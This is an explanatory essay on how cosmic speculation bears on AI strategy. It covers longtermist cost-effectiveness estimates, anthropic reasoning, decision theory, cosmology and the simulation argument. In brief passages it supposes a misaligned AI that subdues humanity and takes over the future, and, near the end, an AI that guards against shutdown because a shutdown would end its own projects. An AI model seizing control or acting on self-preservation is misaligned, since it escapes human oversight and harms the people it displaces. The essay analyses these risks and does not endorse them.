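# Speculative cosmic arguments and AI strategy

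## The four arguments and the ideas they rest on

Some arguments about AI strategy start from possibilities about the universe as a whole. Humanity may be living in a computer simulation, agents in distant galaxies may reason much as people on Earth do, other civilizations may be spreading through space, and the world may be infinite. Each could change what someone concerned with advanced AI should do first. Philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time) have developed most of the arguments. They usually have superintelligence in mind, which means an AI system, or a civilization run by such systems, that is far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

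Suppose a foundation has to choose between funding pandemic prevention and AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers, or humanity, would want on reflection. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made rough estimates for both options and compared them by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives counts as much as saving ten for certain.

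For pandemics they took a risk of about 1 in 22,000 that one ends humanity this century, and assumed that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. For AI they assumed at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred. Their benchmark for doing good in the near term was malaria bednets, at about $4,000 for each life saved. What $100 buys then depends on how many people the future holds:

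| Expected future lives | $100 on pandemics | $100 on AI safety | $100 on bednets (near-term lives only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 200 million lives | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 200 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10^14 (Earth only, no digital minds) | 0.02 | 100 | 0.025 |

The figure for AI safety is 5,000 times the figure for pandemics in every row, because both scale with the number of future lives. The AI figures are less reliable. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports them, and they wrote when very little money went to AI safety, a neglect they call crucial to their argument.

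The enormous numbers of lives are expected totals, in which each scenario is weighted by its probability. Humanity would have about 10^14 future lives if it stayed on Earth for another million years, and 10^36 if it filled the Milky Way, or 10^45 if digital minds are possible. Even a 0.01% credence in the biological Milky Way scenario adds 10^32 lives to the expected total, so the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously outweighs the rest. The size of the future matters to present choices only if their effects last, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states of the world do persist. An extinct species does not come back, and a superintelligence in control of civilization could stay in control as long as civilization lasts. Longtermism holds that because the future could be vast, its survival and direction matter most.

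Whether humanity survives and what direction the future takes are separate questions. A pandemic that kills everyone leaves humanity's share of space unused, while a misaligned AI, one that does not pursue what humanity would want on reflection, might kill or subdue everyone and then settle the stars for its own purposes.

Not all work against catastrophe depends on this reasoning. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports such work without considering the far future. The cosmic arguments could undermine only the additional support that comes from considering the far future, and any ranking of causes that depends on it.

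Carlsmith's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), describes a threat to longtermism that comes from its own habits of thought. Longtermists take scale seriously and follow arguments to strange places, and the same habits lead beyond longtermism. Carlsmith borrows Ajeya Cotra's image of a "train to crazy town", on which longtermism may not be the last stop. Four arguments that lead further along this line matter here.

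- **Simulation.** If humanity lives in a simulation, whoever runs it would need vast computing power to let a vast future unfold, so that future becomes much less likely. Effects on the simulators' own world, on the other hand, begin to count.
- **Distant correlated agents.** In a big enough universe, agents forever out of contact may face choices like ours and reason about them in similar ways, which makes a choice here evidence about choices there. On some theories of rational choice, that is a reason to build AI that also serves values other than humanity's.
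- **Alien civilizations.** If others would settle the regions that humanity leaves empty, extinction costs less than it seems to. A misaligned AI that expands from Earth would take those regions from them as well.
- **Infinite worlds.** If the world already holds infinite amounts of good and bad, a trillion extra good lives leave the totals where they were, and plain addition stops ranking acts. And anyone who accepts fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff beats any certain moderate one, may have to chase infinite payoffs instead of astronomical ones.

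An argument that reduces the value of the future by the same proportion for both of the foundation's options does not change the ratio of 5,000 to 1, although it might make bednets competitive again. To reverse the ranking of the two options, an argument has to reduce the value of one more than the other. The argument from alien civilizations could do that, because it has different implications for extinction and for misaligned AI.

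### What one's own existence is evidence for

The simulation argument and several arguments about aliens draw conclusions from the mere fact that someone exists in a certain situation. Two rules for doing so dominate the literature, and Carlsmith states them in a way that makes them easy to compare. Both start with a prior probability for each way the world might be. In each such world, *n* is the number of observers who have exactly your evidence, and *r* is the number in your "reference class", the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw.

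- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) multiplies each prior by *n*.
- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) multiplies each prior by *n*/*r*.

In both cases one then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people with identical evidence if it lands tails. Someone wakes up knowing all this. Under SIA, the weights are ½ × 1 for heads and ½ × 2 for tails, so heads has a probability of 1/3. Under SSA, the weights are ½ × 1/1 and ½ × 2/2, because everyone in either world shares the evidence, so heads stays at 1/2. If tails instead creates a million people, the probability of heads is about one in a million under SIA and still 1/2 under SSA.

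SSA's answer also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose a fair coin toss produces one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. A human who wakes up and follows SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11. A human who follows SSA also gives heads 1/11 if the reference class includes chimpanzees, but 1/2 if it doesn't. Whether the class includes simulated minds, aliens or future AIs is a practical question that nobody has settled.

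Both rules have problems. SSA leads to the Doomsday argument: if humanity had an enormous future, finding oneself this early in it would be surprising, so one should expect a smaller future. That would reduce the 10^24. SIA avoids this conclusion, but its followers can become almost certain of a theory merely because it implies more observers, whatever the ordinary evidence against it. Taken naively, SIA even makes them certain that the world is infinite, and in an infinite world the counting no longer works. Carlsmith thinks SSA's problems are worse, while Nick Bostrom, whose work set much of the terminology, has defended a version of SSA.

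### Causes and news

The argument from distant agents depends on an older dispute about what makes an act rational. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best causal consequences. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the one whose performance would be the best news about how things are and will be. The two theories give the same answer for most everyday decisions.

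EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A player faces a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. Yesterday a predictor with a 99% success rate guessed her choice, and put the million in only if it expected her to take the opaque box alone. Under EDT, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, for taking the opaque box alone, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000, for taking both. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. A follower of CDT takes both, because the million is already there or already absent, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. The disagreement is over whether someone has any reason to perform an act because it is good evidence of something it cannot cause.

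The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each player faces a near-copy of herself, raises the same dispute with two agents. Without communicating, each player either takes $1 for herself or has $3 sent to the other. Taking leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, so two players who follow CDT both take and get $1 each, although each would have got $3 if both had given.

Suppose, though, that the other player is a near-copy who makes the same choice 90% of the time. A follower of EDT expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 if she gives and $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30 if she takes, so she gives. In general, with these payoffs, she should give whenever her own giving raises the probability that the other gives by more than a third. The other player's location doesn't affect the calculation, so the same reasoning applies to a near-copy in a galaxy that no signal from here will ever reach. It is much harder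 to determine how closely the choices of an evolved alien or an alien AI would track a human's. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the policy of helping the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents help yours, depends on how close that match is.

### How big the world is, and how much of it is in reach

ECL requires a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to contain many civilizations, most of which can never physically affect one another. It need not be infinite, though cosmologists have reasons to take that possibility seriously too.

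One reason is geometry. *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* explains that, in the simplest models consistent with general relativity, a closed space (one that curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere) has a finite volume, and a flat or open space has an infinite one. Cosmologists track curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is negative for a closed universe, zero for a flat one and positive for an open one. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines data from a large galaxy survey with the afterglow of the Big Bang and gets 0.0021 ± 0.0011, within about two standard errors of flat. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the afterglow, assumes no particular model of dark energy, and gets values between 0.22 and 0.33. Those values look far more open, but their error bars are roughly a hundred times as wide, and one of the three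 supernova samples gives a closed value when the nearer supernovae are excluded.

So the evidence is consistent with an infinite universe but doesn't establish one. A closed universe would look the same if its curvature were slight enough, and even flat space can be finite if it has an unusual topology. *How flat can you get?* (2009) calculates the probability that space is infinite by adding the probabilities of a flat universe and an open one, and the sum depends on the prior weight given to each model. The lower limits on the universe's size are firmer. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney cites a 2011 analysis that found, with 99% confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable universe. He knew of no cosmologist who had proposed an upper limit.

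The other reason is inflation, a burst of much faster expansion that may have come before the present kind. In "eternal" versions, inflation ends in some places but continues in others and keeps producing new regions, which makes space infinite. *A small Universe* (2023) rejects this idea as physically inconsistent, and *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010) objects that such a process only tends towards infinity and never reaches it in finite time. According to *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012), a measured curvature beyond about 0.0001 on the closed side would rule out every eternal model. On the open side, it would rule out the "slow-roll" models, in which the field behind inflation changes gradually. The DESI figure is about twenty times that threshold. If it held up as the errors shrank, simple geometry would point to an infinite universe, but one of the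 main physical mechanisms for producing one would be ruled out. The many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps branching, also implies a large world and does not depend on curvature.

Most of what exists is out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) distinguishes two spheres around the Earth that even astronomers confuse. The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us. Its radius is 46.4 billion light years, measured by where its contents are now. The reachable universe, which Ord calls "affectable", is the region that ships or signals leaving today could ever reach. Its radius is only 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion of space is speeding up and light leaving today can never catch up with anything farther away.

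The reachable universe therefore holds about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those that astronomers can observe in principle, and roughly three become unreachable every year. These limits assume that dark energy, whatever drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Turner and colleagues describe mounting evidence that its density changes, and Ord grants that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion were not accelerating.

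The 10^24 future lives, and any aliens who might use the same galaxies, would be in the reachable universe, while the vast majority of the correlated agents in ECL are outside it.

### The kinds of evidence

Arguments from counting observers can shift a probability a long way without new measurements. They cannot supply the prior they start from, and SSA and SIA may shift the probability in opposite directions. We can use decision theory to work out what follows if distant agents' choices correlate with ours, but whether such agents exist and how strong the correlation is are factual questions that it does not settle. In the ethics of infinite worlds, the most solid results are impossibility proofs, which show that certain attractive principles cannot all be true but not which one to give up.

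Astronomers can measure the curvature of space and look for signs of other civilizations, but the light they observe is old, and they see the most distant regions only as they were before any galaxy had formed. Physical and strategic models can estimate some things that telescopes can't show, such as how fast a civilization could spread or when two civilizations would fight. These estimates are only as reliable as the speeds and motives the modeller assumes.

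Surveys record what specialists believe, but few specialists have ever been able to test their beliefs on these questions. Experiments on AI models provide the most direct evidence, because a researcher can give a system Newcomb's problem and see what it chooses. However, these experiments only cover current systems, and a superintelligence might choose differently.

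## The argument that we may live in a simulation

In 2003 Bostrom published an argument about ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a historical period, detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. As Carlsmith sets it out, Bostrom assumes that simulated people can have experiences like ours, and that a technologically mature civilization could run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations with a trivial part of its resources. He then argues that at least one of these statements is true:

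1. Almost no civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations spend much of their resources on ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

If the third statement is true, we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument doesn't settle which of the three is true, so it supports the idea that we live in a simulation only to the extent that we doubt the first two.

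### Counting simulated histories

Suppose that a share *f* of civilizations like ours go on to run ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs *N* simulated histories on average. The first two statements describe two ways for *f* to be tiny. For every unsimulated history there are *fN* simulated ones, so the simulated share of all histories is

*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If 1% of civilizations run 1,000 simulations each, *fN* is 10 and the share is 10/11, or 91%. If only 0.1% of them do, *fN* is 1 and the share is 50%.

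Bostrom had much larger values of *N* in mind. He estimated that simulating all of human mental history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform about 10^42 operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, a millionth of one such computer's capacity could simulate a complete history every second, or about 30 million a year. With *N* at a billion, the simulated share is 99.9% even if only one civilization in a million runs simulations. It drops below 1% only if fewer than about one in 100 billion do. So the first two statements make it unlikely that we live in a simulation only if "almost no" means very close to none.

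The formula counts histories, but the argument is about people. In Carlsmith's example, one civilization of ten people runs a thousand simulations of itself, while another has a billion people and runs none. Half of the civilizations run simulations, so the formula gives a simulated share of 500/501. But only 10,000 people are simulated, out of just over a billion, so the true share is about one in 100,000.

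Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported this error and offered two repairs, either of which they consider sufficient. One is to assume that civilizations that never run simulations don't have vastly larger populations in their early history than those that do. The argument would still work if the difference were a millionfold. If the civilizations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they mature, which is about how many humans have been born so far, the argument would fail only if the others averaged more than 10^17, or 20 billion people at a time for some 100 million years.

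The other repair is to count only people at our own point in history. Suppose we rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of its first one-megahertz processor. Any history with enough births around that date has exactly one person ranked one billionth, however many people live in it, so for people of that rank, counting people gives the same result as counting histories.

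### From a share to a credence

To get from the share of people who are simulated to our own chance of being among them, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, your credence that you live in a simulation should be *x*. This principle is less ambitious than SSA or SIA, because it only divides credence among the people in a world whose make-up you take as given. Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* distinguishes five readings of the principle and argues that none can support the conclusion. On his account, two are false, two don't entail the conclusion, and one entails it only with an extra hypothesis that we have no reason to believe.

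Carlsmith makes the principle more precise by splitting it into two claims. Suppose ten people, nine of them simulated, wake up in identical white rooms. Each has a number from 1 to 10 on their hand, drawn from a hat, and yours is 3. The first claim, which few would dispute, is that your credence in being simulated should be 90% before you consider the number. The second is that the number makes no difference, because a simulated person was as likely to draw a 3 as an unsimulated one. The principle therefore applies to our own situation only if the rest of what we know about the world is as uninformative as that 3.

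It may be informative. Bostrom's simulations need less computing power because they leave things out, including the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and most of the detail of distant stars. If the stars we see are real, we are probably not in one of these simulations. Our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about the capacity of planet-sized computers, so it seems arbitrary to trust science about computers but doubt it about stars. Carlsmith calls this objection "selective skepticism", after Birch's *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, which concludes that there is no good reason to believe the simulation argument's conclusion.

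A related problem is that people in a simulation have never seen the world that contains the computer running it. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Bostrom's computing estimates and, following his argument, gives a third of that credence, or 33%, to living in a simulation. If she also gives her remaining 1% to living in one, her total credence in living in a simulation is 34%. Conditional on living in one, she is then 33/34, or 97%, confident that her simulators' computers are as powerful as she has calculated. That seems far too confident, since all her evidence would come from inside the simulation.

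Carlsmith repairs the argument by no longer treating the computing estimates as a premise. The revised argument limits what anyone can consistently believe. People are "early-seeming" if they seem to themselves to live early in their civilization's history, as we do. Nobody can consistently give much credence to the claim "almost all early-seeming people live in simulations, and I don't". If you think there is a 20% chance that simulated early-seeming people outnumber the others by 999,999 to one, your credence that they do and that you are one of the exceptions can be at most one in five million.

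The constraint still depends on treating our experiences as all the evidence we have. Someone who thinks that seeing a real star provides better evidence than seeing a fake one can reject it. Bostrom and Chalmers (a philosopher of mind who defends a similar argument) answer that learning that almost everyone like you sees fake stars would undermine your trust that yours are real. Carlsmith finds this plausible, and he adds a case that makes the constraint harder to reject. A scientist stands in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her present experiences. She would be rash to feel sure that she is the original, and learning that the copies will see slightly different specks of light would hardly help.

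Even if the constraint holds, it can be satisfied in several ways. Carlsmith works through some of them, starting from the credences that a scientifically minded person might have before hearing the argument:

| | We live in a simulation | Most early-seeming people do | Computing estimates are right | The stars are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 0% | 20% | 99% | 100% |
| Keep the forecast about simulations | 20% | 20% | 99% | 80% |
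| Abandon that forecast | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Allow for simulators whose world is unlike ours | 36% | 16% | 80% | 64% |

He doesn't know which to choose. Abandoning the forecast looks dogmatic, like concluding that the scientist's button must be broken because otherwise she would probably be simulated. Keeping it brings back the 97% problem. The last row reduces that problem, but the argument doesn't determine how much credence to give simulators in an unfamiliar world. The 36% figure depends directly on that credence.

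The constraint also applies more widely than Bostrom's examples suggest. Suppose a world government has bound itself to simulate only squid-like creatures. We could still be simulated, even though we are not squid, because another species might have simulated humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid one day. Carlsmith sees no reason to think this less likely in advance. His best guess is that the argument works in this case if it works in the ordinary one.

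### Thomas's argument for near-certainty

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, defends a much stronger conclusion, that we are far more likely to live in a simulation than not. He starts by supposing that we don't live in one. Our descendants may never simulate worlds like twenty-first-century Earth, but if they do, they may simulate a great many. Even a small chance of a vast number of simulations makes the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people high. According to Harris's *Summary*, Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided that "living in a world like this one" captures nearly all our relevant evidence.

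To see how strong the argument is, suppose that if we are not simulated, there is a 99% chance that no simulated people like us ever exist and a 1% chance that they outnumber unsimulated people like us by a billion to one. At that ratio, we are a billion times as likely to be simulated as not. One percent of a billion is ten million, so the odds that we live in a simulation are at least ten million to one.

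Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but disputes the inputs. The 1% comes from people who assumed they were unsimulated, and anyone who accepts the indifference principle has to revise their credences. Suppose you began with 99% on being unsimulated in a world without simulations and 1% on being unsimulated in a world full of them. It would be consistent with the principle to move that 1% to being simulated and leave the 99% where it is, which gives a 1% credence in living in a simulation. It would also be consistent to keep the 99-to-1 ratio between the two unsimulated cases, which makes you nearly certain that you are simulated.

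The second choice has strange results. Carlsmith imagines a world where simulations seem prohibitively expensive, everyone abhors them, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Forecasters put the chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion ancestor simulations at one in a billion. If people in this world followed Thomas's reasoning, they would be almost certain that they are simulated. It seems more reasonable to revise the forecast.

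Harris describes a separate difficulty in deciding what counts as a world like ours. Our world appears to be more than ten billion years old and to have been lifeless for much of that time, and few simulators would bother to run all those empty years. If a world has to be that old to count, there may be few simulated ones, but if it doesn't, the definition leaves out an important piece of evidence. Thomas could say that a world only has to *look* that old, but then his argument also depends on treating evidence as a matter of appearances.

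### Why civilizations might not run simulations

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, argues that the second of Bostrom's statements is probably true because mature civilizations will probably avoid running ancestor simulations out of self-preservation. It builds on Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, which describes a danger for anyone who runs such simulations without knowing whether they live in one. Simulated people may create simulations of their own, and the computer at the bottom has to run every layer. The people running that computer may shut everything down if the load becomes too great or starts to worry them.

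An obvious objection is that humans have not been very careful about nuclear weapons or the climate. The article answers that those are collective action problems, in which a country that restrains itself alone may lose out, whereas any civilization can protect itself by not running simulations. It adds that civilizations reckless about their own survival are less likely to reach maturity.

To avoid a world in which most histories are simulated, fear of shutdown would have to stop almost every civilization from running simulations, or limit the exceptions to very few simulations each. If it stops all but one civilization in 100,000, and each exception runs a billion simulations, *fN* is still 10,000 and simulated histories make up 99.99% of the total. The fear may also weaken as it spreads, because the more confident a civilization is that nobody runs simulations, the less reason it has to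 worry about living in one. Greene emphasizes that this feedback makes the expected value of running simulations unstable.

### Objections from physics and computation

In 2025 several scientists debated whether anyone could simulate our world. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza, in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used the link between information and energy to estimate what a simulation would require. He considered the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarse version of the Earth that would still match observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, he found the requirements impossible or astronomically large for a universe with physics like ours. A published reply, introduced in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, calls his paper technically impressive but objects that it doesn't address Bostrom's basic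 premise.

The objection is fair, because Bostrom never proposed simulating a planet in physical detail. *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom 2005) uses the example of a book in the reader's hand. The simulation only has to supply the book's look, weight and texture, and can add finer detail if somebody puts the book under a microscope. Similarly, simulators could supply a neutrino detector's readings without simulating the neutrinos.

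The other standard reply is that the simulators' universe may have different physics, a possibility that Vazza allows. But Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from our physics, so if the simulators' physics is different, those estimates no longer give a reason to think that they could run so many simulations. An ancestor simulation is also supposed to reproduce the simulators' own past, so it would be odd for its physics to differ greatly from theirs. Defenders of Carlsmith's version can use the reply, because that version doesn't depend on the computing estimates.

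Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that our universe can't be a simulation. They draw on Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a computer could list its axioms. They argue that a complete account of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, whereas a simulation runs on algorithms.

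The weak point is inferring that a system can't be run from limits on what can be proved about it. A computer can execute a program one instruction at a time even though no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Besides, a program can reproduce any finite record, including everything humans have ever observed. Simulators who only needed to satisfy the simulation's inhabitants would not have to compute the rest, and if their physics differed from ours, they might have machines that aren't limited to algorithms.

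David Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, makes the opposite assumption about physics, that a computer could in principle reproduce any physical process. Given that assumption, he proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the entire universe, including the computer itself. Logic therefore doesn't require a simulated world to be simpler than the world that runs it. His proof doesn't show that anyone could find the energy to run such a simulation, so it is compatible with Vazza's calculation.

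### The stated credences

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence about evenly between the three statements, which puts living in a simulation at about a third. Two years later he thought "something like 20%" was reasonable, because there was no strong evidence for or against any of the three, so each deserved a significant probability. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom has since declined to give a number in interviews.

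*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25%. His estimate depends mainly on how likely he thinks it is that there is a "sim blocker", meaning anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated ones. For instance, simulated people might not be conscious, or simulating them might take too much computing power. If there are no blockers, he argues, we probably live in a simulation.

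In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) combined Bostrom's first two statements into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gave it a prior probability of 50%. Even if somebody does run them, some people live in the unsimulated world. In the simplest version, with *N* simulated worlds and one unsimulated world, the chance that we live in a simulation is therefore ½ × *N*/(*N* + 1), which is always below 50% and approaches it as *N* grows. The calculation is sound, but the 50% ceiling comes entirely from the prior. A prior of 10% that anybody runs simulations would give a ceiling of 10%.

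No observation is likely to settle whether we live in a simulation. Simulators could reveal themselves if they wished, but the absence of glitches is only weak evidence against a simulation. Bostrom points out that anyone able to simulate conscious brains could probably also prevent errors, rewind a few seconds and run them again, or delete the memory of whoever noticed.

Researchers disagree about what we should infer from the discovery that looks most relevant, which is that we can run ancestor simulations and choose to do so. Bostrom held that this would be very strong evidence against his first two statements, and that we should then conclude that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Thomas (2024), in the peer-reviewed version of his paper, denies that running simulations must raise the odds. As Harris explains, most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own, so running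 billions of them could be evidence that we are not in one. Until someone resolves this dispute, a credence in living in a simulation is largely a forecast of what civilizations far more advanced than ours would choose to do with their computers.

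## What a chance of being simulated would change

Work aimed at the far future would achieve little in a simulation that stopped before anyone in it settled another galaxy. A bednet would still protect a child there, if simulated children are conscious. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) estimates how much this difference should matter to altruists who might live in a simulation. By "future fanaticism" he means the belief that short-term effects are negligible compared with far-future ones. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for a different view, about tiny probabilities.

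### Short-term help and long-term work

In a simplified version of his derivation, a civilization has resources *R*, measured by how much conscious experience they can support. It spends a share *k* of them on simulating our period, and each simulation costs *c*, so there are *kR*/*c* simulated copies of our period. Anyone who does a short-term good worth *b* has copies who make the same choice, so the good happens *kR*/*c* times over, plus once in the unsimulated world. Long-term work pays off only in the unsimulated world. If it shifts a share ε of the future, and each unit of that future is worth *v*, it is worth ε*vR*. When there are many simulations, the value of short-term help divided by the value of long-term work is therefore about

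(*bkR*/*c*) / (ε*vR*) = *bk* / (*c*ε*v*).

The ratio does not depend on *R*. A future ten times as large gives long-term work ten times as much to improve, but it also has room for ten times as many simulations in which people do the short-term good. Without simulations, the ratio would be *b*/(ε*vR*), so the advantage of long-term work would grow without limit as *R* grew.

Only relative sizes matter here, so Tomasik counts a short-term good as if it reached everyone on Earth, which makes *b* equal to *c*. He sets ε at a thousandth. A factor of ten reflects uncertainty about which long-term actions help: he might be 75% confident that an action does good in the short run, but only about 53% confident on many far-future questions. Another factor of a hundred reflects the possibility that later generations or AI systems may override what we do. He sets *v* at 10,000 because a tiny fraction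 of future minds may have extraordinarily intense experiences. He guesses that *k* is a millionth, supposing that a ten-thousandth of all future experience goes into ancestor simulations and that 1% of those cover the period just before a civilization spreads into space.

On these guesses, long-term work is still worth ten million times as much as short-term help. If nobody ran simulations, the same figures would put its advantage at 10^31 or more, so the argument shrinks that advantage by a factor of at least 10^24 without reversing the ranking. Short-term help wins only if *k* exceeds ε*v*, which is impossible with Tomasik's figures because ε*v* is 10 and *k* can't exceed 1. But if future experiences were no more intense than ours, and the future were a hundred times harder to steer than he assumes, short-term help would win if more than one part in 100,000 of future computing went into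 simulating our period. Tomasik thinks that share could be close to 100% or below 10^-15.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures make the cancellation easier to see. Suppose that each simulation of our period contains 10 billion people, and that a millionth of all future lives take place in such simulations:

| Expected future lives | Copies of our period | $100 on bednets, all copies | $100 on AI safety | AI safety's advantage |
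|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 million | 2.5 million lives | 1 trillion lives | 400,000 times |
| 10^18 | 100 | 2.5 lives | 1 million lives | 400,000 times |

Without simulations, the advantage would be 40 trillion times in the first row and 40 million times in the second. With simulations, the advantage for pandemic prevention falls to 80 times in both rows, so AI safety still leads pandemic prevention by 5,000 to 1.

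AI safety work would still have value inside a simulation that ran long enough for a catastrophe to happen. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that saves an expected 80,000 lives, or 0.008 lives per $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. So even someone certain of living in a simulation would value AI safety about a third as much as bednets, provided the first billion dollars lowered the risk that much.

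### Why a small credence may or may not matter

People can reach Tomasik's ratio in two ways, which agree as long as the number of simulations is known. One is to count the good that all one's copies do, as above. The other is to reason as a single person who follows SSA and CDT. If there are *n* simulated copies for each original, her chance of being the original is 1/(*n* + 1), so she divides the value of long-term work by *n* + 1 and leaves the value of short-term help unchanged.

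The two methods give different answers when nobody knows whether simulations exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilizations run them on the scale Tomasik guesses, which would mean about 10^24 copies of us, and a 99% chance that nobody runs any. Someone who follows SSA and CDT is 99% confident that she is not simulated, so long-term work loses 1% of its value for her and remains about 10^31 times as good as short-term help. Someone who counts all her copies expects 10^22 of them (1% of 10^24), so for her long-term work is only 10^9 times as good. SIA leads to the same 10^9 because it gives so much more weight to the world full of copies.

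Tomasik takes the second view. He says his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%. The usual reply is that we might not be simulated, and if we aren't, the stakes are astronomical. He grants that this reply might work for people who identify with just one of their copies. How much the simulation argument should change an altruist's priorities therefore depends more on how she reasons about copies than on how likely she thinks she is to be simulated. At Bostrom's 20%, someone who follows SSA and CDT should value the far future about a fifth less, which would change almost none of her decisions.

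The argument also assumes that simulations are short. Tomasik expects that most are, because a civilization can run many short ones with the computing power needed for a long one, and no civilization can simulate more of the far future than its own computers can hold. Another assumption is that simulations contain other people. The economist Robin Hanson has described a simulated party that includes only the guests and whoever is visible from the building. A guest at that party who donated to bednets would help nobody. The argument also requires that copies count. If a thousand identical experiences matter no more than one, repeating a good deed adds little. Tomasik thinks that view is wrong. He also points out that in an infinite universe every possible human experience probably happens somewhere anyway, so on that view preventing any particular pain would be pointless.

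He is chiefly concerned with reducing suffering, and his example of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and die there. This could backfire in a simulation that models insect brains in detail. Fewer insects would require less computing, and the simulators might use the spare computing power to run more Earths with insects on them.

### The risk of ending the simulation

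Greene warns that we might also make the simulators stop simulating us by running simulations of our own. A program whose simulated people run the same program would never finish, and programmers ordinarily terminate programs like that. Greene calls this the hanging problem.

Simulators could alter the simulation instead of ending it, perhaps by changing people's psychology so that they never want to build such computers. Greene thinks this would often defeat the purpose. Historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War would need many runs with slightly different starting conditions, ordinary physics and ordinary human beings. If they changed how people think, the results would no longer help answer the question. Greene claims only that termination is one possibility among many, and serious enough to consider. Simulators could also run the program more slowly. Its inhabitants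 would never notice, but it would occupy the computer for longer.

If, as a precaution, we programmed our own simulations to stop before their inhabitants could start simulating, we would make matters worse, because we would gain evidence that our simulators had done the same to us. Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. Each simulation ends at once if its Margaret decides to run the program. If the real Margaret would run it, nearly all Margarets are simulated, and the one deciding now would probably end her own life by running it. If she becomes confident that she won't run it, she has reason to think that no simulated Margarets exist, and running it looks safe again.

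Greene sees a corresponding danger in trying to find out whether we are simulated. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington described experiments that might show whether the universe is a simulation. Greene argues that anyone deciding whether to run such experiments should consider the chance that simulators would respond by ending the world.

An AI system able to run ancestor simulations would face Margaret's choice on everyone's behalf. An aligned AI could refuse to run them and lose little, since it could use its computers for something else. A misaligned AI might not take this precaution, or it might be more careful than we are, because a shutdown would end its projects too. The risk would be much harder to avoid if simulators objected to the amount of computing itself. Bostrom has suggested that simulating even one technologically mature civilization might take too many resources,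 in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one. An aligned superintelligence would then create as much risk of a shutdown as a misaligned one, and avoiding that risk would mean giving up most of the future that longtermists hope to protect. But the evidence for either version of the risk consists of guesses about the resources and habits of simulators, extrapolated from how people manage computers now.

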